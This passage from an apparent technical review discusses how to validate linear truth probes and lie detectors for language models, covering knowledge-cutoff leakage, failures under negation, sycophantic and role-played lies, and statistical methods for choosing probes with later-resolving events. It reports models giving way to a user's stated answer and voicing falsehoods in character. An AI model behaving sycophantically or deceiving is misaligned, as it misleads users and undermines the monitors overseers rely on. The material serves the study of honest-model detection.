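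A model's knowledge can also end at different dates for different sources. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes this partly to duplicates that developers fail to remove and partly to old text in recent collections of web pages. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) searched the published training text of the model OLMo-2 for statements and minutes from the US central bank's rate-setting committee. The latest one they found was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff.

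A team that wants new facts has a problem if the model has learned facts from after its stated cutoff. Knowledge that ends before the cutoff does no harm. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that this might have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. They also warn that developers may fine-tune a model on user preferences collected after the main training, which can pass on later facts.

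Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as a strict upper limit on how recent its knowledge can be, as long as nobody adds later facts to the system prompt. A team with a truth probe can do at least as well. Probing requires access to the model's internal activations, so the team will often have its own copy of the model, which can't contain anything that happened after the team saved it.

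### Can researchers make an old fact new again?

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers have tried telling models to disregard what they know. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting-tournament questions, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and some after. They measured errors with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The models did better on the older questions. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

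The newer questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff came after that period, scored 0.136 despite the instruction, while GPT-5.1, whose cutoff came before it, scored 0.204. On questions new to both, they scored about the same (0.23 and 0.21). Nearly all of the models' written reasoning was free of references to later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

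A little leaked information can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as pulling the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happens. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If hints in the training text pull the forecast halfway to 1, it becomes 70% and the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

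Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff is an unreliable test for leaks. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, then compared the earlier half with the later half. Four models did significantly better on the earlier half, which would count as a leak under the usual test, although none of the outcomes could have been in their training text. The difference arises because a model's training text is more informative about the period close to its cutoff. A sudden change in accuracy exactly at the cutoff would be better evidence of a leak, as would a comparison with a similar model whose training text could not have included the outcomes.

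Arunkumar and colleagues found a problem with using chance as the baseline. They gave models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2% in that quarter. One small model, trained only on text up to 2011, had an AUROC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024, presumably because its general expectations about dates happened to match the period. A candidate truth probe that does somewhat better than chance on later events may do so for a similar reason.

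### The two-stage cutoff check

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, needed false claims about events that GPT-4o-mini had no information about. An event's date alone didn't guarantee this, so they added a two-stage check.

In the first stage, they took 20 events or topics from after the model's October 2023 cutoff. They asked the model when each occurred, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, and what specific facts it could recall. From its answers, they judged 8 to be unknown to the model and excluded the other 12, many of which were ongoing stories such as climate change and Covid-19.

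In the second stage, they used 800 false claims about the remaining eight. The model had to give a verdict on each claim and choose a basis for it. It chose "no basis" for 398 claims, general knowledge for 370, a familiar conspiracy pattern for 31 and recall of specific facts for 1. For several events, including the Paris Olympics, it chose "no basis" for more than half of the claims. For the 2024 World Economic Forum it did so for 17%, because conspiracy theories about the forum were already common before the cutoff. A model can reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people without knowing what happened at the 2024 meeting.

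The second stage therefore detects cases that dates miss, where old knowledge settles a claim about a new event. But both stages depend on the model's own account of what it knows. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge comes from after a given date, and Grok-4 misstated its cutoff by a year. The method probably failed on one of the eight events, Project 2025, a plan for restructuring the US government. Guo and colleagues' own list of true claims gives its founding date as 2022.

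The check seems more useful for rejecting events as tests of a probe than for approving them. The team should discard an event if the model can produce specific facts about its outcome, but still needs the date even if the model's output disclaims any knowledge.

The wording of a claim can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues examined yes-or-no questions that other researchers had generated from news articles after the events. Even weak classifiers got more than 80% of one set right, partly because newspapers more often report what happened than what didn't. The team testing the probes can avoid this by writing its statements before anyone knows the outcomes.

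### A candidate that changes at the cutoff

Suppose the team finds some old claims that informed people got wrong, and candidate A labels them all correctly. That counts strongly against B, but not against every rival. Nelson Goodman showed why with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined later will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

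By analogy, let candidate G track the truth about anything settled before the model's cutoff and expert expectation about anything settled later. G agrees with A on every old fact, including those that experts got wrong. Suppose experts expect a drug to succeed, but it fails after the cutoff. A can be right about the drug, and G will be wrong. New data can therefore count against G, but not against a similar candidate that switches to expert expectation a year later.

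Another objection is that G has an artificially complicated definition. Goodman replied that complexity depends on the language we start with. If we start with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, then the definition of "green" has to mention a date.

This reply is weaker for a linear probe, because the model limits the features that the probe can combine. Suppose the model represents truth and expert opinion separately, as t and o, each either +1 or −1. A linear probe can add them with fixed weights:

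score = at + bo + (a term that depends on the date)

The weight a must be larger than b for the probe to follow truth before the cutoff whenever truth and opinion conflict, in either direction, and b must be larger than a for it to follow opinion afterwards. The date term can raise or lower all the scores but cannot change which weight is larger, so no choice of weights produces G. The probe could track G only if the model had already combined truth, opinion and date into a single feature. The team could look for such a feature, for instance by altering how the model represents dates and seeing whether the probe's scores change.

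Goodman's own solution was to trust the words that people have used successfully in past predictions. The team could gather a comparable record from older models. ChronoGPT, one of the model families that Arunkumar and colleagues used, has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text up to that date. The team could fit probes to the 2011 version, check whether they switch from tracking truth to tracking expert expectation on events in 2012, and repeat this for other years. If the probes never switched, the team's own probe would be less likely to do so. However, these models have only about 1.5 billion parameters and may not represent expert opinion as a larger model does.

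### Knowledge and forecasts

A probe might behave like G for an ordinary reason. A model can learn how events before its cutoff turned out, but for later events it may have only a forecast, and much of that forecast may come from experts. Paleka and colleagues note that people often publish predictions long before a question resolves. For example, users of the prediction site Manifold had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If a model's best estimate is a copy of the experts' estimate, a perfect probe for what the model takes to be true gives the same answers as a probe for expert opinion. Later events can separate the two probes only where the model's forecast differs from the experts' forecast.

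A team that uses new facts therefore replaces claims whose answers the model might know with claims about which it can often only guess. On the questions that were new to both models, Li and colleagues report scores of 0.23 and 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. New measurements may reduce this problem. The depth of a lake, for example, was already fixed when the model was trained, and the model may be able to work it out from related facts.

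The team must then read a probe's output as a probability. Suppose that the model's activations support a 35% chance that the drug will fail, while experts put the chance at 20%. A good probe for truth should score "the drug will fail" at 0.35, and a good probe for expert opinion should score it at 0.20. Both scores are below 0.5, so both probes label the statement false, and both labels are wrong if the drug fails. The failure would still favour the truth probe by a factor of 0.35/0.20, or 1.75. If the drug succeeds, the result favours the opinion probe by 0.80/0.65, or about 1.2. Either outcome alone is weak evidence, and combining many outcomes requires a rule for scoring probabilities.

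A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a good probability. The team fitted its probes to settled claims, where the right answer was always yes or no, so the fitting never tied a score such as 0.35 to a probability. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that probes with only two classes cannot represent a model's lack of knowledge, and proposes a third class, "neither". That would help the team distinguish forecasts that draw on what the model knows from those that don't. But a probe that answered "neither" to every question about the future would never be wrong about later events, so the team could not use those events to test whether it tracked truth.

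## What happens when truth probes meet data unlike those they were fitted to?

Researchers have mostly tested truth probes on use-novel facts, which people already knew but did not use when fitting the probes. These facts differ from the fitting data in wording, subject or setting, and different changes reveal different properties that a probe may be detecting instead of truth.

### Negated statements

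The simplest change is to add the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that probes fitted to plain statements failed on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues explained this by proposing that truth occupies two dimensions of a model's activations. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe's score is then roughly

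score = at + btp

where a measures how far the probe relies on a general truth direction, and b how far it relies on a direction that reverses under negation. On plain statements the score is (a + b)t, so fitting cannot tell the two directions apart. On negated statements it is (a − b)t, so the probe gives reversed answers whenever b is larger than a.

Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the general truth direction and the direction that reverses under negation depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their city probes got negated statements backwards, although the same probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. At layer 7, the direction that reverses accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for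 about 33%. The general direction dominated in the middle layers, where the city probes also worked on negated statements. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth directions.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, put more weight on the model's general ability. They fitted probes to plain statements on six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on the negated statements for none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Some of the failures may therefore come from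 the choice of layer.

### Harder questions and how to read a low score

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder to check. At layer 25, the city probes still worked on statements that joined two facts with "and". They did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe fitted to similar statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. Probes fitted to one-step sums also did worse on two-step sums, and worse still on three-step sums.

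A low score can mean that the probe measures the wrong thing, or that the activations contain little information about the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* separates these explanations by comparing a score with two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input can predict, and the ceiling is the most that the full input allows. The share of the available range that a probe recovers is

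(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In a controlled task where the floor and ceiling for a probe's score were known, a change in the data lowered the score from 0.64 to 0.40. The change also lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47 and raised the floor from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore scored 78% of the way from floor to ceiling before the change and 82% after it. The new data contained less information, but the model represented about the same proportion of it.

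The same calculation helps with the counting results. A probe fitted directly to the five-city statements scored 0.82, which gives a rough ceiling for linear probes. The two-city probe scored 0.57, so it achieved only (0.57 − 0.50)/(0.82 − 0.50), or about 22%, of the possible gain over chance and missed most of the available information about truth. Poulis and colleagues point out that the model can check a two-city statement by comparing two remembered facts, without counting. The two-city probe may therefore track something like "these cities match what the model remembers" instead of truth, although the five-city statements are also longer, which could explain some of the drop. The result for three-step sums is less informative, because even a probe fitted to them scored just 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct, which left little for any other probe to recover.

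Some changes of format cause less trouble. Bao and colleagues used a probe fitted to simple statements to judge Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, about 55% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that only about a fifth of the rejected answers were correct, so the probe's rejections were informative. But it also accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

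On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probes fitted to simple statements generally did better than probes fitted to MMLU itself. This is good evidence that fitting probes to simple statements can find something general. Bao and colleagues caution that what the probes find is probably a mixture of fact and widely accepted belief, which trivia and exam questions cannot separate.

### A professor's answer and a politician's leaning

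New data can also contain a feature that a model represents more prominently than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods meant for questions that people cannot label reliably. Some of these methods, such as CCS, use no labels, while others use labels only for a much easier task.

Their first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many school maths problems. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the punctuation of one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense by less than 2. The professor's answer exposed agreement with an authority as a rival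 to truth. This rival is fairly close to candidate B, except that the prompt itself supplies the opinion.

The second dataset contained political claims with unrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, most methods gave answers that matched leaning better than correctness. A small model may not have learned whether many of these claims are correct, so leaning may have been easier for the methods to find. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

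Canavan and colleagues then tried an idea that would appeal to a team with many candidates, which is to keep them all and trust each according to its record on easy facts:

1. Generate 128 or 256 probes, either at random or by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most.
2. Measure each probe's AUROC on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
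3. Give each probe a weight proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1).
4. Add up the weighted scores.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy statements gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. This weighting removes probes that track nothing useful, but it can't separate aliased features, because it gives them the same weight.

The easy statements were also a poor test of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* found that a classifier using only the wording could label 97% to 99% of such number comparisons correctly. Canavan and colleagues tried adding other simple facts in preliminary tests, with similar results.

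Combining probes helped in some cases. On the political claims, ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that tracked whether a claim was correct more than its political leaning. Some of these ensembles weighted the probes by their agreement with one another, so the probes' record on easy facts may not explain the improvement. The PCA ensembles still had the problem with toxic comments, and Canavan and colleagues conclude that no method they tried was reliable.

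### When the user expects a particular answer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of statements on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. Probes fitted to any one of these types worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on two kinds of lie.

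In the sycophantic kind, the researchers asked a science or maths question, then asked it again after a user with relevant expertise had stated a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they labelled the reply a lie. That label is correct only if the model still represents its first answer as true. A person might change her mind when a mathematician disagrees with her, and if the model does something similar, a truth probe should not flag the reply. A probe fitted to these examples separated the replies labelled as lies from the rest almost perfectly, so the activations record whether the model gave way, but they may not represent the new answer as false.

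Training a model as a chat assistant seems to affect this result. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes fitted to factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, they scored 0.62 and 0.59. A team that updates its model therefore needs to test its probes again.

The other kind of lie came after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because this user expects falsehoods, Ying and colleagues counted true statements as the lies. Under that labelling, a probe that perfectly tracked factual truth would score 0, and one that perfectly tracked whether statements met the user's expectation would score 1. A score near 0.55 means the probes tracked neither cleanly.

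Ying and colleagues also found a way to predict how well a probe will transfer. The obvious measure is the cosine of the angle between it and a probe fitted to the new data. But most directions in activation space hardly vary, and differences along them have little effect on the scores. Their measure takes this into account:

r = wₐᵀΣw_b / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × w_bᵀΣw_b)

Here wₐ and w_b are the two probes, and Σ describes how the activations vary together on the new data. Suppose activations vary by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another, and the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). The probes point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but r is 0.998 because the activations barely vary along the direction on which the probes disagree.

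Across pairs of datasets, r, the correlation between two probes' scores, accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The strong result for r is not very surprising, because one of the two probes had been fitted to the correct labels for the new data. A team with finished candidate probes can still use r, since it can be calculated on new statements before anyone knows the answers. A high value means that the candidates will mostly agree on those statements.

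### Past beliefs and assumed characters

People once believed many things now known to be false, so old beliefs can separate truth from endorsement. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studies models playing 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. For each character, it uses 120 false statements that the person would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on matching topics that the person would have rejected. All the statements are false, so any difference between the two sets must come from something other than present-day truth.

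The probe's scores were scaled so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. After Llama 3.3 70B was fine-tuned on examples of a character's speech, old false beliefs that the character would have accepted averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the character would also have accepted. Fine-tuning had raised the score of the false beliefs by only 0.05. If these figures are on the same scale, the false beliefs already scored about 0.38 before fine-tuning, well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe was therefore probably picking up some plausibility as well as truth.

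The models' behaviour supports the view that role-play changes their answers more than their representation of the facts. When the researchers challenged false claims that the fine-tuned model had made in character, it defended them only 14% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised this to 62% and raised the probe scores by 0.12.

The study's probe for past beliefs is nearly perpendicular to its truth probe (a cosine of −0.003), which also suggests that truth and endorsement are distinct. Ying and colleagues' results make this weaker evidence than it appears, because two probes' scores can still be related when their cosine is near zero, although the researchers reduced this problem by rescaling the activations.

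The researchers in that study supplied the statements that the probes read. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had the models produce the falsehoods themselves. They prompted three models to act as 15 characters, among them a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers to questions that the character would answer falsely. Each false answer was paired with a true one that the model gave as an ordinary assistant.

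In the first version of the test, a probe could succeed just by noticing which prompt the model had received, because only the false answers came with a character. In the second version, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt. They then built three smaller tests, each of which sets truth against one rival:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt contains examples that reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the more probable one.
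- **Character's belief:** the prompt says, for instance, that Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13, but that she may or may not say so.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]".

The table gives AUROCs for the new probe and four of the eight earlier ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the researchers fitted the probe to | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
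|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts, stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus answers to prompts demanding falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

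The "Did you lie?" probe seemed to work well until it was tested with both answers following the same prompt. The probe in the first row most resembles the team's candidates. It passed the likelihood test, which is evidence that it isn't candidate C, but it did poorly on the characters, perhaps partly because its fitting data contained no conversations.

Every earlier probe in the table failed on compliance. Von Klinski and colleagues attribute such failures to accidental correlations in the fitting data. That explanation fits the first row less well, because the probe there was fitted to plain statements, which contain no instructions to obey. Another possibility is that the model represents "false" and "against instructions" in similar ways.

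The last row is the researchers' own probe. For a third of its fitting data, they told the model always to answer wrongly, supplied both a right and a wrong answer, and labelled each by whether it was true. This is much the same fix as Jayabahu's mixture of ally and rival trials. The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are partly accommodation, because the researchers designed the fitting data to rule out those two alternatives. The 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because no such characters appeared in the fitting data.

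Other explanations remain possible. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three small tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on characters with the same prompt, so some unidentified feature must have caused this failure. The researchers also kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the truth always matched the assistant's usual answer, and a probe for informed opinion could have done just as well.

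Von Klinski and colleagues' probe also gives reason to question Ying and colleagues' main conclusion. Ying and colleagues fitted one probe to all their datasets together, and it worked well on every one, including the lies on which the narrower probes had failed. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that probes fitted to narrow data miss it. But in the dataset where the user expects falsehoods, they labelled the statements so that the probe had to rank false ones above true ones. Von Klinski and colleagues used the opposite labels after a similar instruction, and a linear probe on the same 70-billion-parameter model learned those too. So a probe's success on varied data does not establish that it measures factual truth. Whether it does depends on what the researchers counted as true when they wrote the labels, and a team interested in drug trials needs labels that follow the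 facts whatever the user expects.

### Events after the cutoff

No published study seems to have fitted truth probes to known facts and then compared them on events after the model's cutoff. The experiments on negation, sycophancy and role-play test probes on data that are use-novel but not temporally novel.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) came closest in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events from articles in the prompt. They fitted a probe to forecasts with known outcomes to predict whether the model's answer to a new question would be correct.

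On 3,020 held-out forecasts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.756, almost the same as the 0.758 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe was better calibrated. Its probabilities differed from the actual success rate by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the model's. For example, forecasts that the model put at 93% were correct only 70% of the time. On questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, the average gaps were larger, at 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for the model. Those questions came from late 2025 and early 2026, after the release of Qwen3-8B in April 2025, though the later forecasting training may have added newer facts.

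These results show that a probe can provide useful information about events the underlying model could not have read about. Sarfati and colleagues fitted their probe to forecasts, so the results do not show that a probe fitted to settled facts could do the same. The researchers also did not test truth against a rival explanation for the probe's success. The model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer and roughly 30% of the time when they didn't, so the probe may partly have detected whether the answer was in the prompt.

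Anyone who runs the missing experiment will also have to allow for a lower maximum score. Suppose that, given a model's information, half of a set of statements about the future each have a 70% chance of being true, and the other half each have a 30% chance. Even a probe that recovered those probabilities exactly would have an AUROC of 0.70. A probe that scored 0.65 would look weak beside the near-perfect results on city facts, but it would be three-quarters of the way from chance (0.50) to the maximum.

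## How can later-resolving facts be used to choose among candidate probes?

A team can run the missing experiment with existing mathematics, by scoring its candidate probes the way statisticians score weather forecasters, comparing their recorded probabilities with what happened. The team needs to be most careful that nobody uses an outcome to shape the candidates, the questions or the scoring.

### The procedure

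1. Freeze the candidates, along with the copy of the language model, the layer, the wording of the prompt and which end of each direction means "true". If the team can still change any of these after seeing an outcome, the outcome can influence the choice.
2. Collect open questions from a source chosen in advance, and pick out those on which the candidates disagree. The others take just as long to resolve but do little to separate the candidates.
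3. Record each candidate's probability for each statement, and the rule for judging the outcome. Without a written rule, the team could interpret an ambiguous result in favour of the candidate it prefers.
4. Wait for the outcomes, and have people who haven't seen the candidates' answers judge them.
5. Score the probabilities with a proper scoring rule (defined below) and keep the candidate with the best total.

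Methods such as CCS find a direction without determining which end means "true", so the team needs to decide this itself. For their unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher AUROC. That is a reasonable way to measure what a method has found, but a team that used its outcomes to choose the end could turn a candidate with 2 right answers out of 10 into one with 8. The team can instead use familiar claims, taking "true" to be the end where statements like "The city of Paris is in France" lie.

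Choosing questions on which the candidate probes disagree saves a lot of waiting. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies a similar problem in systems that combine learned perception with logical rules, where several wrong interpretations can satisfy the rules. It estimates that the number of labels needed under random labelling is inversely proportional to how often the interpretations disagree. If two candidates disagree on a quarter of the questions, the team needs about four random questions for each useful one. The paper also describes a greedy strategy that repeatedly labels the example that eliminates the most rivals. The team would need each answer before choosing the next question, which is impractical when answers take months. It would do better to choose a whole batch at once, so that every two candidates disagree on at least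 one question.

The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. It is never above 0, and higher is better. If A gives the drug a 35% chance of failing and B gives it 20%, and the drug fails, A scores ln 0.35, or −1.05, and B scores ln 0.20, or −1.61. The difference of 0.56 is the logarithm of 1.75, the likelihood ratio calculated earlier. Comparing total log scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios.

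*Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) defines a scoring rule as proper if the correct probability has the best expected score. The log score and the Brier score are proper, but the distance between forecast and outcome is not. If an event has a 35% chance of happening, a forecast of p has an expected distance of 0.35 + 0.3p, which is smallest when p is 0. Scoring by distance would therefore reward a probe for rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1.

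The log score can also mislead if a probe's scores are poor probabilities. Suppose probe A gives 0.99 to its preferred answer on each of ten disputed questions and gets eight right. Its total is 8 ln 0.99 + 2 ln 0.01, or about −9.3. Probe B gives 0.6 to the opposite answers, gets two right, and totals about −8.4. B wins because A gave its two wrong answers 0.99. If A had given 0.8 each time, it would have totalled about −5.0 and won. Before freezing the candidates, the team should therefore adjust their scores on a separate set of questions that resolved after the model's cutoff, so that about 80% of statements with a score of 0.8 are true.

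### Eight right out of ten

Suppose the team puts 40 open questions to candidates A and B. They give the same label on 30 and opposite labels on 10, and A turns out to be right on 8 of those 10. Assume that one of the two is the better guide, and that on disputed questions it errs independently 20% of the time. Since there are only two labels, B is right exactly where A is wrong. The likelihood ratio for A is then

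(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) = (0.8/0.2)⁶ = 4⁶ = 4,096

If the better candidate errs 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5⁶, or about 11.

A and B are either both right or both wrong on each of the 30 questions they agree on, so those terms cancel from the ratio. But if both candidates got 20 of the 30 wrong, the team should doubt that either one tracks truth.

Most of the uncertainty in this calculation comes from its assumptions. The table shows how the ratio changes with the error rate, and how it changes if the ten questions are five pairs that always resolve together, such as two trials of the same drug. In that case, A is right on four pairs and wrong on one.

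| Error rate of the better candidate | Ten independent questions | Five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,096 | 64 |
| 30% | 161 | 13 |
| 40% | 11 | 3.4 |

If the team treats every error rate from 0 to 50% as equally plausible, the ratio for ten independent questions is about 30. That is decent evidence, but someone who started with odds of 20 to 1 against A would end up only slightly in its favour.

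Some practical evidence favours the cautious figures. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, use nearly the same formula to choose among ready-made classifiers. A right answer multiplies a candidate's weight by (1 − ε)/ε relative to a wrong one, where ε is an assumed error rate. They found that setting ε to the best classifier's error rate could put too much weight on each answer, and that larger values led to better choices. If the best classifier errs 10% of the time, for example, that setting is ε = 0.1, which gives a factor of 9.

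*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) deals with related errors more directly. Its method estimates how often each candidate confuses one category with another, so a single label changes the candidate's expected performance on other examples in that category. Across 26 image and text tasks, the method found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half the time. But it starts by treating the candidates' combined predictions as provisionally correct. If most of a team's probes track informed opinion, this starting point would favour B before any outcome was known.

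The calculation also compares A only with B. A's record of 8 out of 10 is only about 7 times as probable for a candidate that errs 20% of the time as for one that guesses, so most of the 4,096 comes from B's poor record.

### How long to wait

Recorded probabilities are usually closer together than this example suggests. If A's 35% is correct and B says 20%, A's average advantage in log score is

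0.35 ln(0.35/0.20) + 0.65 ln(0.65/0.80) ≈ 0.06

per question. The team would need about 50 independent questions like this to expect a likelihood ratio of 20.

A short record of forecasts can be misleading. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, list forecasts for the seven games of the 2019 World Series, including those of an imaginary fan who gives the Washington Nationals a 60% to 80% chance of winning each game. The Nationals won four of the seven. On those figures, the fan has a better total log score than the Las Vegas betting odds, by a factor of about 1.2. Choe and Ramdas also compared the betting odds with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts over 25,165 games. The betting odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games.

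Because outcomes arrive one at a time, the team may want to stop as soon as one candidate is clearly ahead. Frozen probabilities limit the risk of doing so. If B's probabilities are correct, the chance that the likelihood ratio for A over B ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the team checks. Henzi and Ziegel construct similar measures, known as e-values, that allow stopping at any time without assumptions about what generates the outcomes. Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference in score so far, and don't assume that the questions are independent. Their main theorems require scores with a fixed range, so they apply to the Brier score but not to the ordinary log score.

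### The best of many candidates

With many candidates, one may do well by luck. Suppose that 1,024 candidates guess independently. The chance that at least one gets ten out of ten right is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 63%

If 1,024 candidate probes do no better than independent coin flips on twenty yes-or-no questions, the chance that at least one gets all twenty right is about 0.1%. Doubling the number of candidates doubles the expected number of perfect records by luck, and adding one question halves it. If the team could reverse each probe's direction after seeing the outcomes, it would in effect have 2,048 candidates and would need one more question to compensate.

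Maher's coin-tossing calculation illustrates the same problem. If exactly one of the 1,024 candidates is a perfect guide, a candidate with ten correct answers has only about a 50% chance of being that one.

Real truth probes will make mistakes, so the team needs more questions than this. A candidate that is right 80% of the time will typically get 16 out of 20. Among 1,024 guessers, about six will score at least that high. With 40 questions, the good candidate will typically get 32, and the expected number of guessers that score at least that high falls to about 0.09.

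Candidates fitted to the same model don't give independent answers, so the chance that one scores well by luck depends more on the number of different answer patterns than on the number of vectors, as in Burns's reply to Roger. Like Mayo's researchers with their twenty factors, the team must count every candidate it scored on the outcomes, including those it doesn't report. It doesn't need to count candidates it rejected before any outcome arrived.

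### Using the outcomes twice

Suppose A wins, and the team notices that both of its mistakes were about archaeology. The team tries another layer, adds archaeology examples to the fitting data, and obtains a new candidate that gets all ten questions right. The ten outcomes were not in the fitting data, but the team used them to design the new candidate. The perfect score is therefore accommodation, and the team needs new questions to test the candidate.

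Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much using held-out data to choose a classifier can inflate its measured accuracy on that data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and held out half. They selected attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both halves, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. Its accuracy was more than 63% on the held-out half, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new examples.

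They also give a bound on the damage. Someone who has seen k yes-or-no answers about the held-out data could have received any of 2ᵏ sets of answers, and might have designed a different hypothesis in response to each. The chance of a misleading fit can therefore be up to 2ᵏ times as high as for a hypothesis fixed in advance. Learning only that A beat B supplies one such answer, while learning which of ten questions A got right supplies ten, which is potentially as harmful as trying 1,024 candidates.

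Reusable-holdout methods restrict how much the analyst learns about the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, in which the analyst submits a classifier without seeing those data. If the classifier's accuracy on them is close to its accuracy on the training data, the algorithm returns the training figure. If not, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. In the experiment with random labels, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. The number of classifiers Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the amount of held-out data, but the number of times the analyst can overfit grows only with the square of that amount. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes an alternative that gives only yes-or-no answers and can test a wider range of hypotheses.

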